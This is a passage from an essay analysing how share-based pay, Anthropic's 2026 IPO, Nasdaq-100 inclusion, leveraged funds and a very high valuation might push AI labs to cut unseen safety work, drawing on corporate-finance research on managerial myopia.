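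None of this proves that the cuts destroyed value, since nobody can observe what the missing projects would have earned. A follow-up paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans 2019), describes this as a general obstacle for the field. It looked instead at share buybacks and takeovers, where researchers can at least track what happens to the shares afterward. Buybacks and takeovers made when more stock was vesting preceded worse long-run returns.

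AI labs pay their employees heavily in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and that OpenAI had stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares to vest. At a private company, vesting dates matter less than the dates of organized share sales, because vested shares are hard to sell at any other time.

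An Anthropic employee who planned to sell the permitted tenth of their shares on the first day of trading had an *a* of about 10% for their personal wealth, well above the 4.8% threshold. The founders couldn't sell then, and they plan to give most of their shares away, so their *a* may be much lower. It isn't zero, because a founder who plans to donate shares soon may want the price to be high on the day of the donation. At Google DeepMind, where staff receive shares in Alphabet, a decision about one model has much less effect on anyone's pay.

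Much of this stock belongs to people with little say over releases, so the average *a* among staff isn't the company's *a*. The vesting study also covers ordinary listed companies, whose chief executives had an average of $785,000 vesting per quarter. A founder with $20 billion might not care about a 2% price move, or might care for reasons other than money.

### Selling new shares and keeping staff

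A company that needs outside money also has to care about today's price, even if its managers never sell a share. Stein treats a shortage of cash as one reason managers put more weight on the current price. If a company is about to sell 10% of itself to new investors, a higher price lets it raise the same amount while giving up a smaller stake. A manager acting for the existing owners should then put a weight of roughly 10% on the current price and 90% on long-run value.

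Measured by the share of the company bought with new money, *a* was nearly 7% in Anthropic's May 2026 round and about 10.5% in the IPO and the private sale alongside it. Both are above the 4.8% threshold, so the funding motive for myopia was probably strongest before the public owned any shares. That motive is much weaker now that Anthropic has the cash from those sales, at least until computing bills use up that cash. OpenAI, which was still negotiating its valuation with private investors in December, is closer to Anthropic's position in the spring.

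Private investors have an advantage over stock-market traders because they can ask to see more before they invest. If a fund that is about to invest $5 billion asks about testing, a lab might struggle to hide that it has cut back.

Unvested shares also give staff a reason to stay. When the share price drops, that reason weakens, and the company has to offer more shares or cash to match a rival. That could hurt the long-run value of a lab that depends on a few hundred researchers, so even a manager who doesn't care about the share price for its own sake would have to watch it. Staff can also act together, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when most employees threatened to leave.

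In Stein's model, managers also face the threat of a hostile takeover, in which a buyer bypasses them and appeals to shareholders. The founders' voting share makes such a takeover nearly impossible at Anthropic.

### What finance chiefs admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed senior finance staff, mostly chief financial officers, and got answers from 401 companies. Of those who responded, 78% said they would give up economic value in exchange for smoother earnings.

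The researchers also described a quarter in which the company was about to miss its earnings target. Of the executives at listed companies, 79.9% said they might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said they might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 7.9% would change their accounting assumptions. At technology companies, 90.0% might cut spending and 71.8% might delay a project. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many thought these choices did less harm than missing the target, which can cause expensive problems.

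Among private companies, 86.4% would cut such spending, slightly more than among listed companies. Only 46 private companies took part, so the difference means little, but private ownership clearly didn't remove the temptation. Private companies gave different reasons, with about 70% saying that meeting earnings benchmarks helps them keep to the terms of their loans, against 26.5% of listed ones. A lab with large debts to its chip suppliers might therefore feel much the same pressure whoever owned its shares.

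Only about 10% of the people Graham and colleagues approached responded to the survey, and executives may not act as they say they would. But they are unlikely to overstate how much of their owners' money they would waste.

### Whether impatient owners make it worse

The survey doesn't show whether the type of shareholder matters. *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (Bushee, 1998) examined companies whose earnings were about to fall by an amount small enough for a cut in research spending to prevent it. Managers were less likely to make the cut when institutions such as pension funds and investment firms owned more of the company. But they were more likely to cut when a large proportion of the company's institutional investors were "transient", meaning that they trade often and buy shares that have been rising.

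Later work supports both claims. McConnell and Wahal (1998), in *Do Institution Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?*, found that companies with institutional shareholders invest more in equipment and research than companies owned by individuals. *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* links such shareholders to more innovation. It suggests this is because a large institution can tell bad luck from bad management, so a chief executive is less likely to be fired after profits fall. By contrast, *Institutional ownership and marketing myopic management* links a strong presence of short-term institutions to lower spending on marketing and research.

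Transient owners also seem to affect share prices, so their impatience could influence a manager who never speaks to them. Bushee found in *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?* that when these owners held a large share of a company, its stock price gave too much weight to near-term earnings and too little to long-term ones. The distortion was large enough for a trading strategy to profit from it.

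*Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* (Cremers, Pareek and Sautner, 2020) studies companies that had just joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. Joining brought in short-term investors for reasons that had little to do with the companies' plans. This avoids much of the problem that frequent traders might choose companies that were going to cut research anyway. After joining, the companies cut long-term investment and reported higher earnings, and their share prices rose for a while before falling back. This is close to what the argument about AI labs predicts, though these companies were small and the spending was ordinary research.

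Short-horizon investors can also help a company. *Adapting to Radical Change* (Giannetti and Yu, 2021) examined companies hit by large and lasting shocks. Those with more short-term institutional investors had smaller losses in sales, investment and jobs, and did better in the long run. They also introduced new products and replaced executives more often. Investors who can leave quickly may force managers to face bad news. At an AI lab, this pressure could increase or reduce risk-taking, because the bad news might be a rival's faster model or a safety failure of the lab's own.

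### Listed companies against private ones

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. But the private companies mostly had a few owners who also ran the business, unlike a private lab that raises tens of billions of dollars from funds every few months.

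*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) may be more relevant to Anthropic. It compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Because the two groups could differ in many ways, Bernstein used swings in the Nasdaq just after the filing, which lead some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. After going public, companies produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited those patents roughly 40% less. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms' technology.

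Bernstein's results suggest that an IPO could weaken safety work even if no manager decides to cut it. Researchers who become rich at the listing may leave, and the lab may replace them with people who are less experienced or less worried about risk, which a count of safety staff wouldn't show.

Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago doubts that American companies as a whole are too short-sighted. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he points out that critics have made this charge since around 1980. If they had been right, decades of neglected investment should have lowered profits by now, yet profits have been high as a share of the economy. Investors have also put large sums into young companies with no profits, a point the AI boom has made much stronger.

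This is a good reason to reject the idea that stock markets can't fund long-term projects. It is weaker evidence against Stein's narrower claim about work that investors can't see, because investors in the labs have mostly funded growth and computing capacity, which they can see. Even decades of profits might not reveal missing safety work, since a company that skips a precaution against a once-in-a-century accident will usually look slightly more profitable for a very long time.

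### Would half-yearly reports help?

If quarterly reporting creates the temptation, an obvious remedy is to report less often. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called this part of an effort to encourage companies to go public and stay public (Atkins 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*). *SEC Proposes Shift to Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, by the law firm Stradley Ronon, also lists reducing short-termism as an SEC aim.

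Investors mostly oppose the SEC's proposal to let companies report semiannually instead of quarterly. The law firm Goodwin found that about 99% of the individually filed comment letters opposed it (Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026)). In a survey of more than 2,500 members by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, about 70% were against giving companies the choice. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, predicts that the SEC will go ahead anyway. The rule was still a proposal on November 24, when several Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. If the SEC adopts it, companies could switch as early as 2027.

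Evidence is mixed on whether more frequent financial reporting leads companies to invest less. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that American companies cut investment after they began to report more often in the mid-twentieth century. But *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no clear effect on investment when Britain required more frequent reports in 2007 or when it dropped the requirement in 2014.

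Stein's model suggests one reason for the mixed results. Half-yearly reports give managers fewer occasions to inflate their figures. But six months of results contain proportionally less noise than three, so investors would be right to give each report more weight, which would increase the reward for inflating the figures.

Forecasts may matter more than the reports themselves. Minow (2026), in *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule*, quotes Marcie Frost, the head of the Californian pension fund CalPERS, who thinks the SEC would do more for long-term thinking by discouraging companies from forecasting their quarterly earnings. That fits the vesting study, in which executives sold their shares right after optimistic forecasts. It also fits Graham and colleagues' finding that finance chiefs at companies that gave more guidance worried more about the uncertainty a missed benchmark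 would create. Anthropic could decline to forecast its quarterly revenue, and it wouldn't need the SEC's permission.

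## Index inclusion: owners who must buy and rarely sell

Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, a list of about 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21, 2026. Many of the funds that buy its shares around then will be index funds, which hold the shares in a published list in set proportions, whatever the price or the outlook for the next quarter. An index fund normally sells a company's shares only when the company leaves the list or its weight in the list falls, or when the fund's own investors withdraw money. Index funds are therefore almost the opposite of short-term holders, so if impatient owners make labs careless, index funds ought to reduce that carelessness.

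### How a new listing gets into an index

Index inclusion means that a company is added to an index, which obliges the funds that track the index to buy its shares. If a company enters at a weight of 1%, a $100 billion fund that tracks the index needs $1 billion of the company's shares. The fund is already fully invested, so it has to sell a little of everything else, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) explained before SpaceX's listing. When Anthropic enters an index, the funds that track it will therefore sell small amounts of Nvidia, Alphabet and their other holdings. Anthropic gets none of the money, because the funds buy from existing shareholders.

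Until this year, a new listing had to trade for at least three months before it could join the Nasdaq-100, and then usually had to wait for the annual review in December. On May 1, Nasdaq (2026) brought in much faster entry for very large companies. A new listing now normally joins after its fifteenth trading day if its total market value at the end of its seventh would rank it among the 40 largest companies in the index.

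Professional investors mostly supported the change, according to Nasdaq's summary of the consultation (2026). Several individuals objected, in nearly identical letters, that it could steer index money into unproven or overpriced companies. Nasdaq had a commercial reason to move quickly because it competes with other exchanges for listings. According to Ars Technica's *S&P 500 rejects SpaceX, also blocking entry for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX had asked for fast index entry as a condition of its listing. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on June 12 and joined the index on July 7.

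Anthropic only just made the December date. A fast entry close to the annual review takes effect with the review if the company's seventh trading day is no later than the last trading day of November. Anthropic's seventh trading day was November 30, so listing one day later would have delayed its entry until at least December 29.

Nasdaq also changed how it treats companies with a small free float, the share of their stock available for public trading. Previously, a company with a float below 10% couldn't join the index, while one just above 10% counted at the full value of its listed shares. Now there is no minimum, but Nasdaq counts a company at no more than three times the value of its float. In an example from Nasdaq (2026), a $1 trillion company that floats 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion, enters the index as if it were worth $180 billion.

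About $24 trillion is tied to the S&P 500 (Bloomberg, *S&P Weighs Rule Changes That Would Speed SpaceX S&P 500 Entry*, 2026), some 30 times the amount that tracks the Nasdaq-100. In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) refused to relax its rules for giant companies. Before joining, a new listing must still trade for 12 months, have a float of at least 10%, and report a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. Anthropic therefore can't join before November 2027.

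Most other providers chose to add new listings quickly. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) reports that the wait is usually about five trading days for Morningstar and FTSE Russell indexes and ten for MSCI's. MSCI added Anthropic after the close on November 30, and FTSE Russell is adding it in its December review (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

### How much the funds will buy

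Funds with over $800 billion track the Nasdaq-100, and published estimates of how much Anthropic stock they must buy range from $4.6 billion to $12.7 billion. The lowest is from Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports market estimates of about $6 billion. The highest is from JPMorgan, cited in *Anthropic纳入纳指100 被动买入或远不及预期* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

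Dividing each estimate by $800 billion gives the implied index weight. The last column uses Anthropic's December 3 market value of $1.58 trillion, as reported in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

| Estimated buying | Implied index weight | Portion of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| $6 billion | 0.75% | 0.4% |
| $12.7 billion | 1.6% | 0.8% |

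So even on the highest estimate, these funds would buy less than 1% of the company. At Anthropic's value of roughly $2 trillion when trading opened on its first day, their share would be about 0.6%.

中财网 attributes the gap between the estimates to the float rule, which it says the lower figures take into account. This explanation doesn't fit Nasdaq's numbers very well. In Nasdaq's example, $180 billion of counted value was about 1% of the index in March. The 1.127 billion Anthropic shares in public hands traded near $92 on November 30, the date Nasdaq uses to set the weights. Three times that float is worth about $311 billion, or 1.7% of the index, which would require nearly $14 billion of buying. The index has probably grown since March, which would bring the figure closer to JPMorgan's.

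If the float counts only once, the same calculation gives $4.6 billion, or $6.1 billion at the December 3 price of $121, almost exactly matching the two lower estimates. It looks as though at least one forecaster left out the tripling. But the match may be a coincidence, and the forecasters may have counted different sets of funds, since Inquisitr attributes $4.5 billion of the $6 billion to a single fund, Invesco QQQ.

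JPMorgan estimated that funds would buy $4.3 billion of SpaceX stock when it joined the index (Quartz, 2026), while Parekh puts the figure at about $8.5 billion. Days after SpaceX joined, its weight was 1.25% (The Motley Fool, 2026). At that weight, funds with $800 billion would hold $10 billion of SpaceX stock, though some of that may reflect price changes after they bought. Parekh's estimate was closer, which is another reason to expect funds to buy more than $6 billion of Anthropic stock.

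Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) cites a forecast by the bank Berenberg that funds tracking all the main indexes could buy over $19 billion of stock in the first month. The research firm Intropic expected them to buy 29% of the shares sold in the IPO. That would be about 2.4% of the company but about 2% of the votes on most matters, because the founders' special share carries just over half the votes and 42% of shares are non-voting.

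Index funds' holdings should grow as lock-ups end. Nasdaq doesn't count locked shares as float until they unlock, but it updates the float every quarter. If all the shares due to unlock by February 2 counted as float at the March review, Anthropic would pass the one-third threshold at which Nasdaq counts every listed share, and its weight could more than double. Index funds would then have to buy more stock just as employees and early investors were free to sell. Over a few years, a good part of the company could pass from people who chose Anthropic to funds that must hold it because it is in the index.

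### What inclusion does to the share price

In *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* (1986), Andrei Shleifer studied companies that joined the S&P 500 from September 1976 onward. Their shares rose by nearly 3% when S&P announced the additions and kept the gain for at least ten days. Gains were larger when index funds bought more. Inclusion shouldn't change what a company will earn, so the funds' buying wouldn't have pushed the shares up if plenty of investors had been ready to sell at the going price.

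The effect has since almost vanished. Greenwood and Sammon, in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that the average gain on joining the S&P 500 fell from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% between 2010 and 2020, even though index funds had become far larger. Traders now predict additions and buy early to have shares ready to sell to the funds. Many new members also come from an index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sell while S&P 500 funds buy.

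Anthropic isn't moving up from a smaller index, and its float is small. JPMorgan's figure of $12.7 billion for index fund purchases is about 9% of the value of the shares sold in the IPO, which is a lot to buy around one date. But the shares that unlock on December 15 are worth almost three times what the funds would need to buy. The entry date was also easy to predict, since Business Standard published it two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

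The stock initially gained only about 2% in after-hours trading following Nasdaq's announcement on December 3. Its rise of about 8% during that day's regular session came before the announcement. According to MarketWatch, the price had climbed nearly 50% from its closing low in six sessions. An index effect of one or two percent would be hard to detect within a move that large, and it seems unlikely to change how anyone runs the company.

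### Managers who can't afford to leave it out

Inclusion also affects fund managers who choose their own shares, because many of their clients compare their returns with an index. Suppose Anthropic makes up 1.6% of the index and its share price rises by half. A manager who owns none of it falls about 0.8 percentage points behind the index, which is enough to make the year's results look poor. Owning roughly the index weight is safe for the manager's career, even if the manager thinks the shares are overpriced or the lab is reckless.

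This benchmark effect could encourage risk-taking more directly than the price effect does. *The Benchmark Inclusion Subsidy* (Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, 2021) models fund managers who want to hold the shares in their benchmark mainly to avoid falling behind it. That extra demand makes it cheaper for companies in the index to fund new projects, especially riskier ones. Risk in the model means uncertain returns, as with a giant training run that might not pay off. It doesn't include catastrophes that mostly harm outsiders, but a lab that can finance bigger gambles may take more of both kinds of risk.

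The effect depends on how many managers use the index as a benchmark. The S&P 500 is a much more common benchmark than the Nasdaq-100, so most of this demand may not appear until Anthropic qualifies for it. Before then, S&P's profit test could give a lab slightly short of four profitable quarters a reason to trim spending or bring forward a release. Finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues they would do similar things to meet an earnings target, but nobody has shown a lab doing this.

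### Do index funds keep watch?

Index fund managers who dislike a company's plans can't sell its shares in protest, so they have to rely on votes and private conversations. Researchers disagree about how well managers use these tools.

*Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (Appel, Gormley and Keim, 2016) gave the more favorable answer. It compared the smallest companies in the Russell 1000 index with the largest in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. Index funds hold companies in proportion to their size within the index, so they own more of a company at the top of the Russell 2000 than of a nearly identical one at the bottom of the Russell 1000. The companies with more index-fund ownership had more independent directors, fewer takeover defenses, more equal voting rights and better long-run performance.

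*Do Exogenous Changes in Passive Institutional Ownership Affect Corporate Governance and Firm Value?* (Schmidt and Fahlenbrach, 2017) used changes in the same indexes and found nearly the opposite. More passive ownership led to more powerful chief executives and fewer new independent directors. Joining the Russell 2000 also brings in short-term investors, which makes it harder to attribute any change to the index funds alone.

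Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index managers have little reason to work hard at oversight. If a manager charges clients 0.1% a year and months of its work raise the value of a $10 billion holding by 1%, the clients gain $100 million and the manager gains $100,000 a year in fees. Clients of rival index funds gain just as much without paying for the work. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index managers, spent less than 0.2% of their fees on overseeing companies. The three also have reasons to avoid annoying executives, whose companies choose who runs their employees' pension plans.

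The two accounts are largely compatible. An index manager can adopt a policy in favor of independent directors once and apply it to thousands of companies with almost no extra work. Judging whether Anthropic has tested a model for long enough is harder, because it requires specialists, access to confidential results and a willingness to argue with the company. Bebchuk and Hirst say index managers neglect this kind of oversight.

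### Patient owners and risk

The argument that a changing investor base makes labs take more risks starts with the claim that the new owners may sell within months. Index funds weaken that claim because they are about the least likely owners to do so. Investors can trade shares of a fund like Invesco QQQ all day, but they mostly trade with each other. The fund doesn't sell its Anthropic shares because of one bad quarter. It has to sell them only if withdrawals exceed new money, and then it sells a little of every company it owns.

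But managers can easily ignore an owner who never sells. Some investors restrain managers by threatening to sell, and a lab's managers know that an index fund can't make that threat, whether over a dangerous release or a weak quarter. Index funds also don't correct a price that is too high or too low. If they held much more of the company, the remaining traders would set the price, and those traders could be impatient.

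*Does Joining the S&P 500 Index Hurt Firms?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2020) studies the overall effect on companies that joined the index between 1997 and 2017. Their share prices became less informative, some aspects of their governance got worse and their return on assets fell. These findings are a reason not to assume that index money makes a company better run. They don't show that index funds made managers reckless, since a small drop in returns could just as well come from managers who had grown comfortable.

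### The universal-owner argument

Some investors own so much of the economy that they can't escape the harm one company does to the rest of it. They are usually called universal owners, a term that James Hawley and Andrew Williams did much to popularize in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). The harm is an externality for the company, but it lowers the value of the owner's other shares.

Suppose rushing a model would add $15 billion to an AI lab's value but raise the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the disaster would destroy $20 trillion of value at other companies. The added risk would cost those companies an expected $20 billion. Someone who owns only the lab's shares would still come out ahead, but an investor with 5% of every company would gain $750 million on the lab and lose an expected $1 billion on the rest. If index funds acted on this calculation, a shift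 in ownership toward them would make labs safer.

The best evidence that index funds might influence the companies they own comes from research on climate change. Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021) found in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street focused their private talks on large companies with high emissions. Companies in which the three held more stock later emitted less carbon, and this link grew stronger as the three made public commitments on climate change.

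Azar and colleagues didn't prove that the talks caused the cuts. A company can also lower its reported emissions by selling a dirty power plant, which does nothing for the climate. Even if the talks did lead to real cuts, the result may not carry over to AI. An investor can compare two companies' tonnes of carbon, but no comparable number exists for the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The commitments also didn't last. Vanguard left the main climate alliance for fund managers in 2022, and BlackRock followed in January 2025.

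Roberto Tallarita objected in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that a fund manager owes legal duties to each fund separately and can't hurt one fund to help another. A Nasdaq-100 fund owns only about 100 companies, many of which profit from AI, and its investors might lose more from a slowdown than they would gain from a slightly lower chance of disaster. Even a fund that held every share in the world would still accept too much risk, because it has no stake in the lives and livelihoods of people who own no shares.

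Fund managers could also be sued for pressing rival AI labs to delay their models together, even if they had good reasons. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output and raise prices.

### Votes on AI at the big technology companies

The largest index managers have already had chances to press technology companies about AI by voting on shareholder proposals at annual meetings. Most of these proposals only ask for a report or a new committee, and companies don't have to comply even if one passes.

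In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of misinformation made with generative AI. The proposals won roughly one vote in six at each company. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, that was over 40% of the votes he did not control. A proposal that Amazon create a board committee on AI got about 10% the same spring. In December, about 36% of the votes at Microsoft favored a report on how the company obtains its training data.

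The two biggest index managers rarely supported proposals of this general kind. In the 2024 season, Vanguard's funds backed none of the 400 environmental and social proposals they considered at American companies. That category usually includes proposals about AI misinformation. BlackRock backed about 4% of 493 environmental and social proposals worldwide in the year to June 2024, and under 2% the year after. BlackRock usually said the proposals were too prescriptive or would not improve shareholders' returns.

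Other broad owners voted differently. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Legal & General, a large British index manager, supported a request in early 2024 that Apple disclose more about its use of AI. So index investing doesn't force investors to side with management. These votes are only a rough guide to how index managers would respond to a dangerous model, because the proposals mostly concerned misinformation, data and disclosure.

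American regulators have since made it harder for shareholders to put pressure on companies. In February 2025 the SEC warned that large investors could lose the right to use a simpler disclosure form if they tied their votes for directors to specific demands, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies. That November the SEC said it would stay out of most disputes over whether a company could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot, which gave companies more freedom to exclude proposals from their 2026 meetings.

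This kind of vote may be some way off at Anthropic. Under the rules in force in 2025, shareholders could submit a proposal only after holding at least $25,000 of voting stock for a year, or less stock for longer. Someone who bought in the IPO would qualify in November 2027 at the earliest, and the founders could still vote the proposal down.

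## Momentum investors, high prices and the pressure to justify them

Momentum investors buy a share because its price has risen and sell it because its price has fallen, whereas index funds buy it at any price. Some short-term investors follow momentum, but many don't. For example, a trader who buys Anthropic shares after a bad week, hoping for a rebound, is betting against momentum. Investors who believe in a company's long-run growth differ more clearly from momentum investors, because they treat a fall in price without bad news as a reason to buy more.

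Momentum investing has often been profitable. In *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) tested a strategy of buying the American shares that had done best over the previous six months, betting against those that had done worst, and holding both positions for six months. It earned about 12% a year between 1965 and 1989. If the positions were held longer, part of the gain disappeared over the next two years, which suggests that the buying had pushed some prices too high.

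Nobody knows yet how much of Anthropic momentum investors own. Funds that follow momentum by formula usually need six to twelve months of price history, which Anthropic won't have until mid-2027. For now, any momentum investors in the stock are probably traders using their own judgement.

### Anthropic's first two weeks and SpaceX's first six months

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's share price | Other news |
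|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 (offer price) | Planned range had been $70–78 |
| November 19 | $111.50 at the open, $97.17 at the close | US indexes at seven-month lows |
| November 20 | $88.91 at the close, after trading near $83 | Nvidia and AMD each fell over 13% |
| November 24 | $82.78 in early trading | Wider sell-off in technology shares |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close | Training delay and rumors about encryption |
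| December 3 | $121.04 at the close | Nasdaq-100 entry announced that evening |

The early falls had little to do with Anthropic itself. Its stock fell 8.5% on November 20, less than the big chipmakers' stocks (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). Investors were worried about interest rates, returns on AI spending and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive.

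Press valuations make the swings look larger than they were because some count only existing shares, while others also include staff options and similar claims. At about $89 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion on the first count and $1.6 trillion on the second. Much of the apparent fall from $1.76 trillion on the first day to about $1 trillion nine days later came from switching between the two counts.

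On Anthropic's first day of trading, net retail buying was about a fifth to a quarter of the $250 million that Vanda Research had predicted (Reuters, *Anthropic IPO could draw record retail buying, Vanda Research says*, 2026). Only 0.2% of Vanguard's self-directed clients bought the stock that day, compared with 0.5% for SpaceX in June. The median buyer spent about $1,950, though 2.2% of buyers put more than half their portfolio into the stock.

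Some people who got shares at the offer price also had a reason not to sell at once. Almazora notes that Fidelity can bar clients from future IPOs if they sell within 15 days, and that Robinhood may do the same if they sell within 30 days. Because of these limits, which run out in December, selling in the first two weeks may understate how many of these people wanted a quick profit.

SpaceX sold shares at $135 in its popular June listing, and the price fell below that about a month later (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). In October the price rose 7.8% one day and fell 9.1% the next (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23*). By November 27 it was $127.44. Such a decline is fairly normal. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, looked at six big technology IPOs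 from Facebook's onward and found that five were below their first-day close six months later.

### Funds that have to chase the price

Options on Anthropic, which are contracts to buy or sell its shares at a set price, started trading on November 23. They let traders bet on the company without owning any of it. When SpaceX options began trading in June, 1.8 million contracts, each normally covering 100 shares, changed hands on the first day (Prior, 2026).

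Two leveraged funds also launched on November 23 (24/7 Wall St. 2026, *Tradr launches ANTT and ANTZ*). One aims to return twice the daily move in Anthropic's stock, and the other aims to return twice the inverse of that move. Before the IPO, fund companies had filed plans for ten such funds, half of which would bet against the stock (Ehsan 2026, *Wall Street Already Has 10 Leveraged Anthropic ETFs Lined Up*).

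These funds follow momentum automatically, buying after the stock rises and selling after it falls. Suppose the upward and downward funds each start with $1 billion of investors' money, so the first holds a $2 billion position in Anthropic and the second a $2 billion bet against it. If the stock rises 10%, the upward fund's position grows to $2.2 billion and its investors' money to $1.2 billion. To keep the position at twice the investors' money, it must buy another $200 million. The downward fund's bet also grows to $2.2 billion, but its investors' money shrinks to $800 million, so it must buy $600 million to cut the bet to $1.6 billion. After a 10% fall, the upward fund would instead have to sell $200 million and the downward fund $600 million.

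So even people who think Anthropic is overpriced can amplify its rises. The effect is probably small for now, since more than $80 billion of Anthropic's shares changed hands on the first day of trading. But it would matter in Stein's model, where managers cut unseen safety work if the extra profit raises the share price enough. If every 1% move set off trades that moved the price another 0.25%, and each further move did the same in proportion, the total move would be a third larger. In the case where a manager had to put 7.5% of the weight on today's price before cutting safety work, 5.7% would then be enough.

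### What a $2 trillion price requires

Anthropic was briefly worth $2 trillion on its first day, counting staff options and similar claims. For a company of that value to return 10% a year for ten years without paying dividends, it must end up worth

$2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $5.2 trillion.

If investors then paid 25 times yearly profit, as they often do for a large and still growing company, Anthropic would need to earn about $207 billion a year. If it also increased its number of shares by 2% a year to pay staff and raise money, it would need to earn about $253 billion. Saudi Aramco earned $161 billion in 2022, a record at the time.

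At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, and the company was roughly breaking even before accounting adjustments. To justify its price with a 30% profit margin, it would need about $690 billion of annual revenue, ten times its current level. Reaching that in a decade would require growth of 26% a year. The price isn't absurd, since Anthropic grew 45% in the third quarter alone, but very few companies have kept growing at 26% a year from such a large base.

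The requirement also changes with the share price. Between November 24 and December 3, the stock rose from about $83 to $121. By the same arithmetic, that added about $71 billion to the yearly profit shareholders needed by 2036. The increase is larger than Anthropic's current annual revenue.

### Jensen's argument about overvalued companies

Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) that a share price far above a company's real value can do more damage than one that is too low. By definition, such a company can't earn enough to justify its price except by luck. Its managers can admit this and watch the price fall, or they can try to make the company look worth its price. They may begin with ambitious projects and acquisitions that are unlikely to be profitable. When those disappoint, managers may start to manipulate the accounts, and some go on to commit fraud.

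Jensen's main example was the energy company Enron. He guessed that it was worth about $30 billion when the stock market valued it at nearly $70 billion. In trying to defend the extra $40 billion, its managers destroyed a sound business. The usual remedies, share-based pay and takeovers, don't help much because owning shares gives managers more reason to defend the price, and nobody profits from taking over an overpriced company.

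Enron was chosen as an example because it ended badly, but acquisitions provide broader evidence. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, measured how buyers' share prices moved when they announced takeovers. The buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion from 1998 to 2001, compared with $7 billion in all of the 1980s. A small number of deals by companies with extremely high valuations caused the losses, and without those deals the buyers' shareholders would have gained.

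A high price doesn't always have this effect. Amazon's shares fell more than 90% after the dot-com boom, and the company mostly carried on with its plan.

For an AI lab, the obvious way to defend a very high price is to build a far more capable model quickly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors, the core of its business plan. Many safety researchers consider this the most dangerous thing a lab could do. If it's also the most likely route to $207 billion a year, pressure to justify the price would push managers toward taking that risk.

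But Jensen's argument applies only to managers who know, or at least suspect, that the price is too high. Anthropic's leaders may well think it is too low, given what they expect from AI. They might still take the same gamble, but mostly out of conviction rather than because of the share price. Their stock sales don't suggest much worry about the near-term price. Dina reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the IPO, under 1.5% of a stake worth over $20 billion.

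### Investment that follows the share price

Overvaluation can also affect a company whose managers aren't trying to justify its share price, because selling overpriced shares is a cheap way to raise money. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, predicted that this would matter most to companies that have to sell shares to invest. They ranked American companies from 1980 to 1999 on an index of financial need, which is higher for companies with little cash, low cash flow and heavy debts. Investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices in the neediest fifth of companies as in the least needy fifth.

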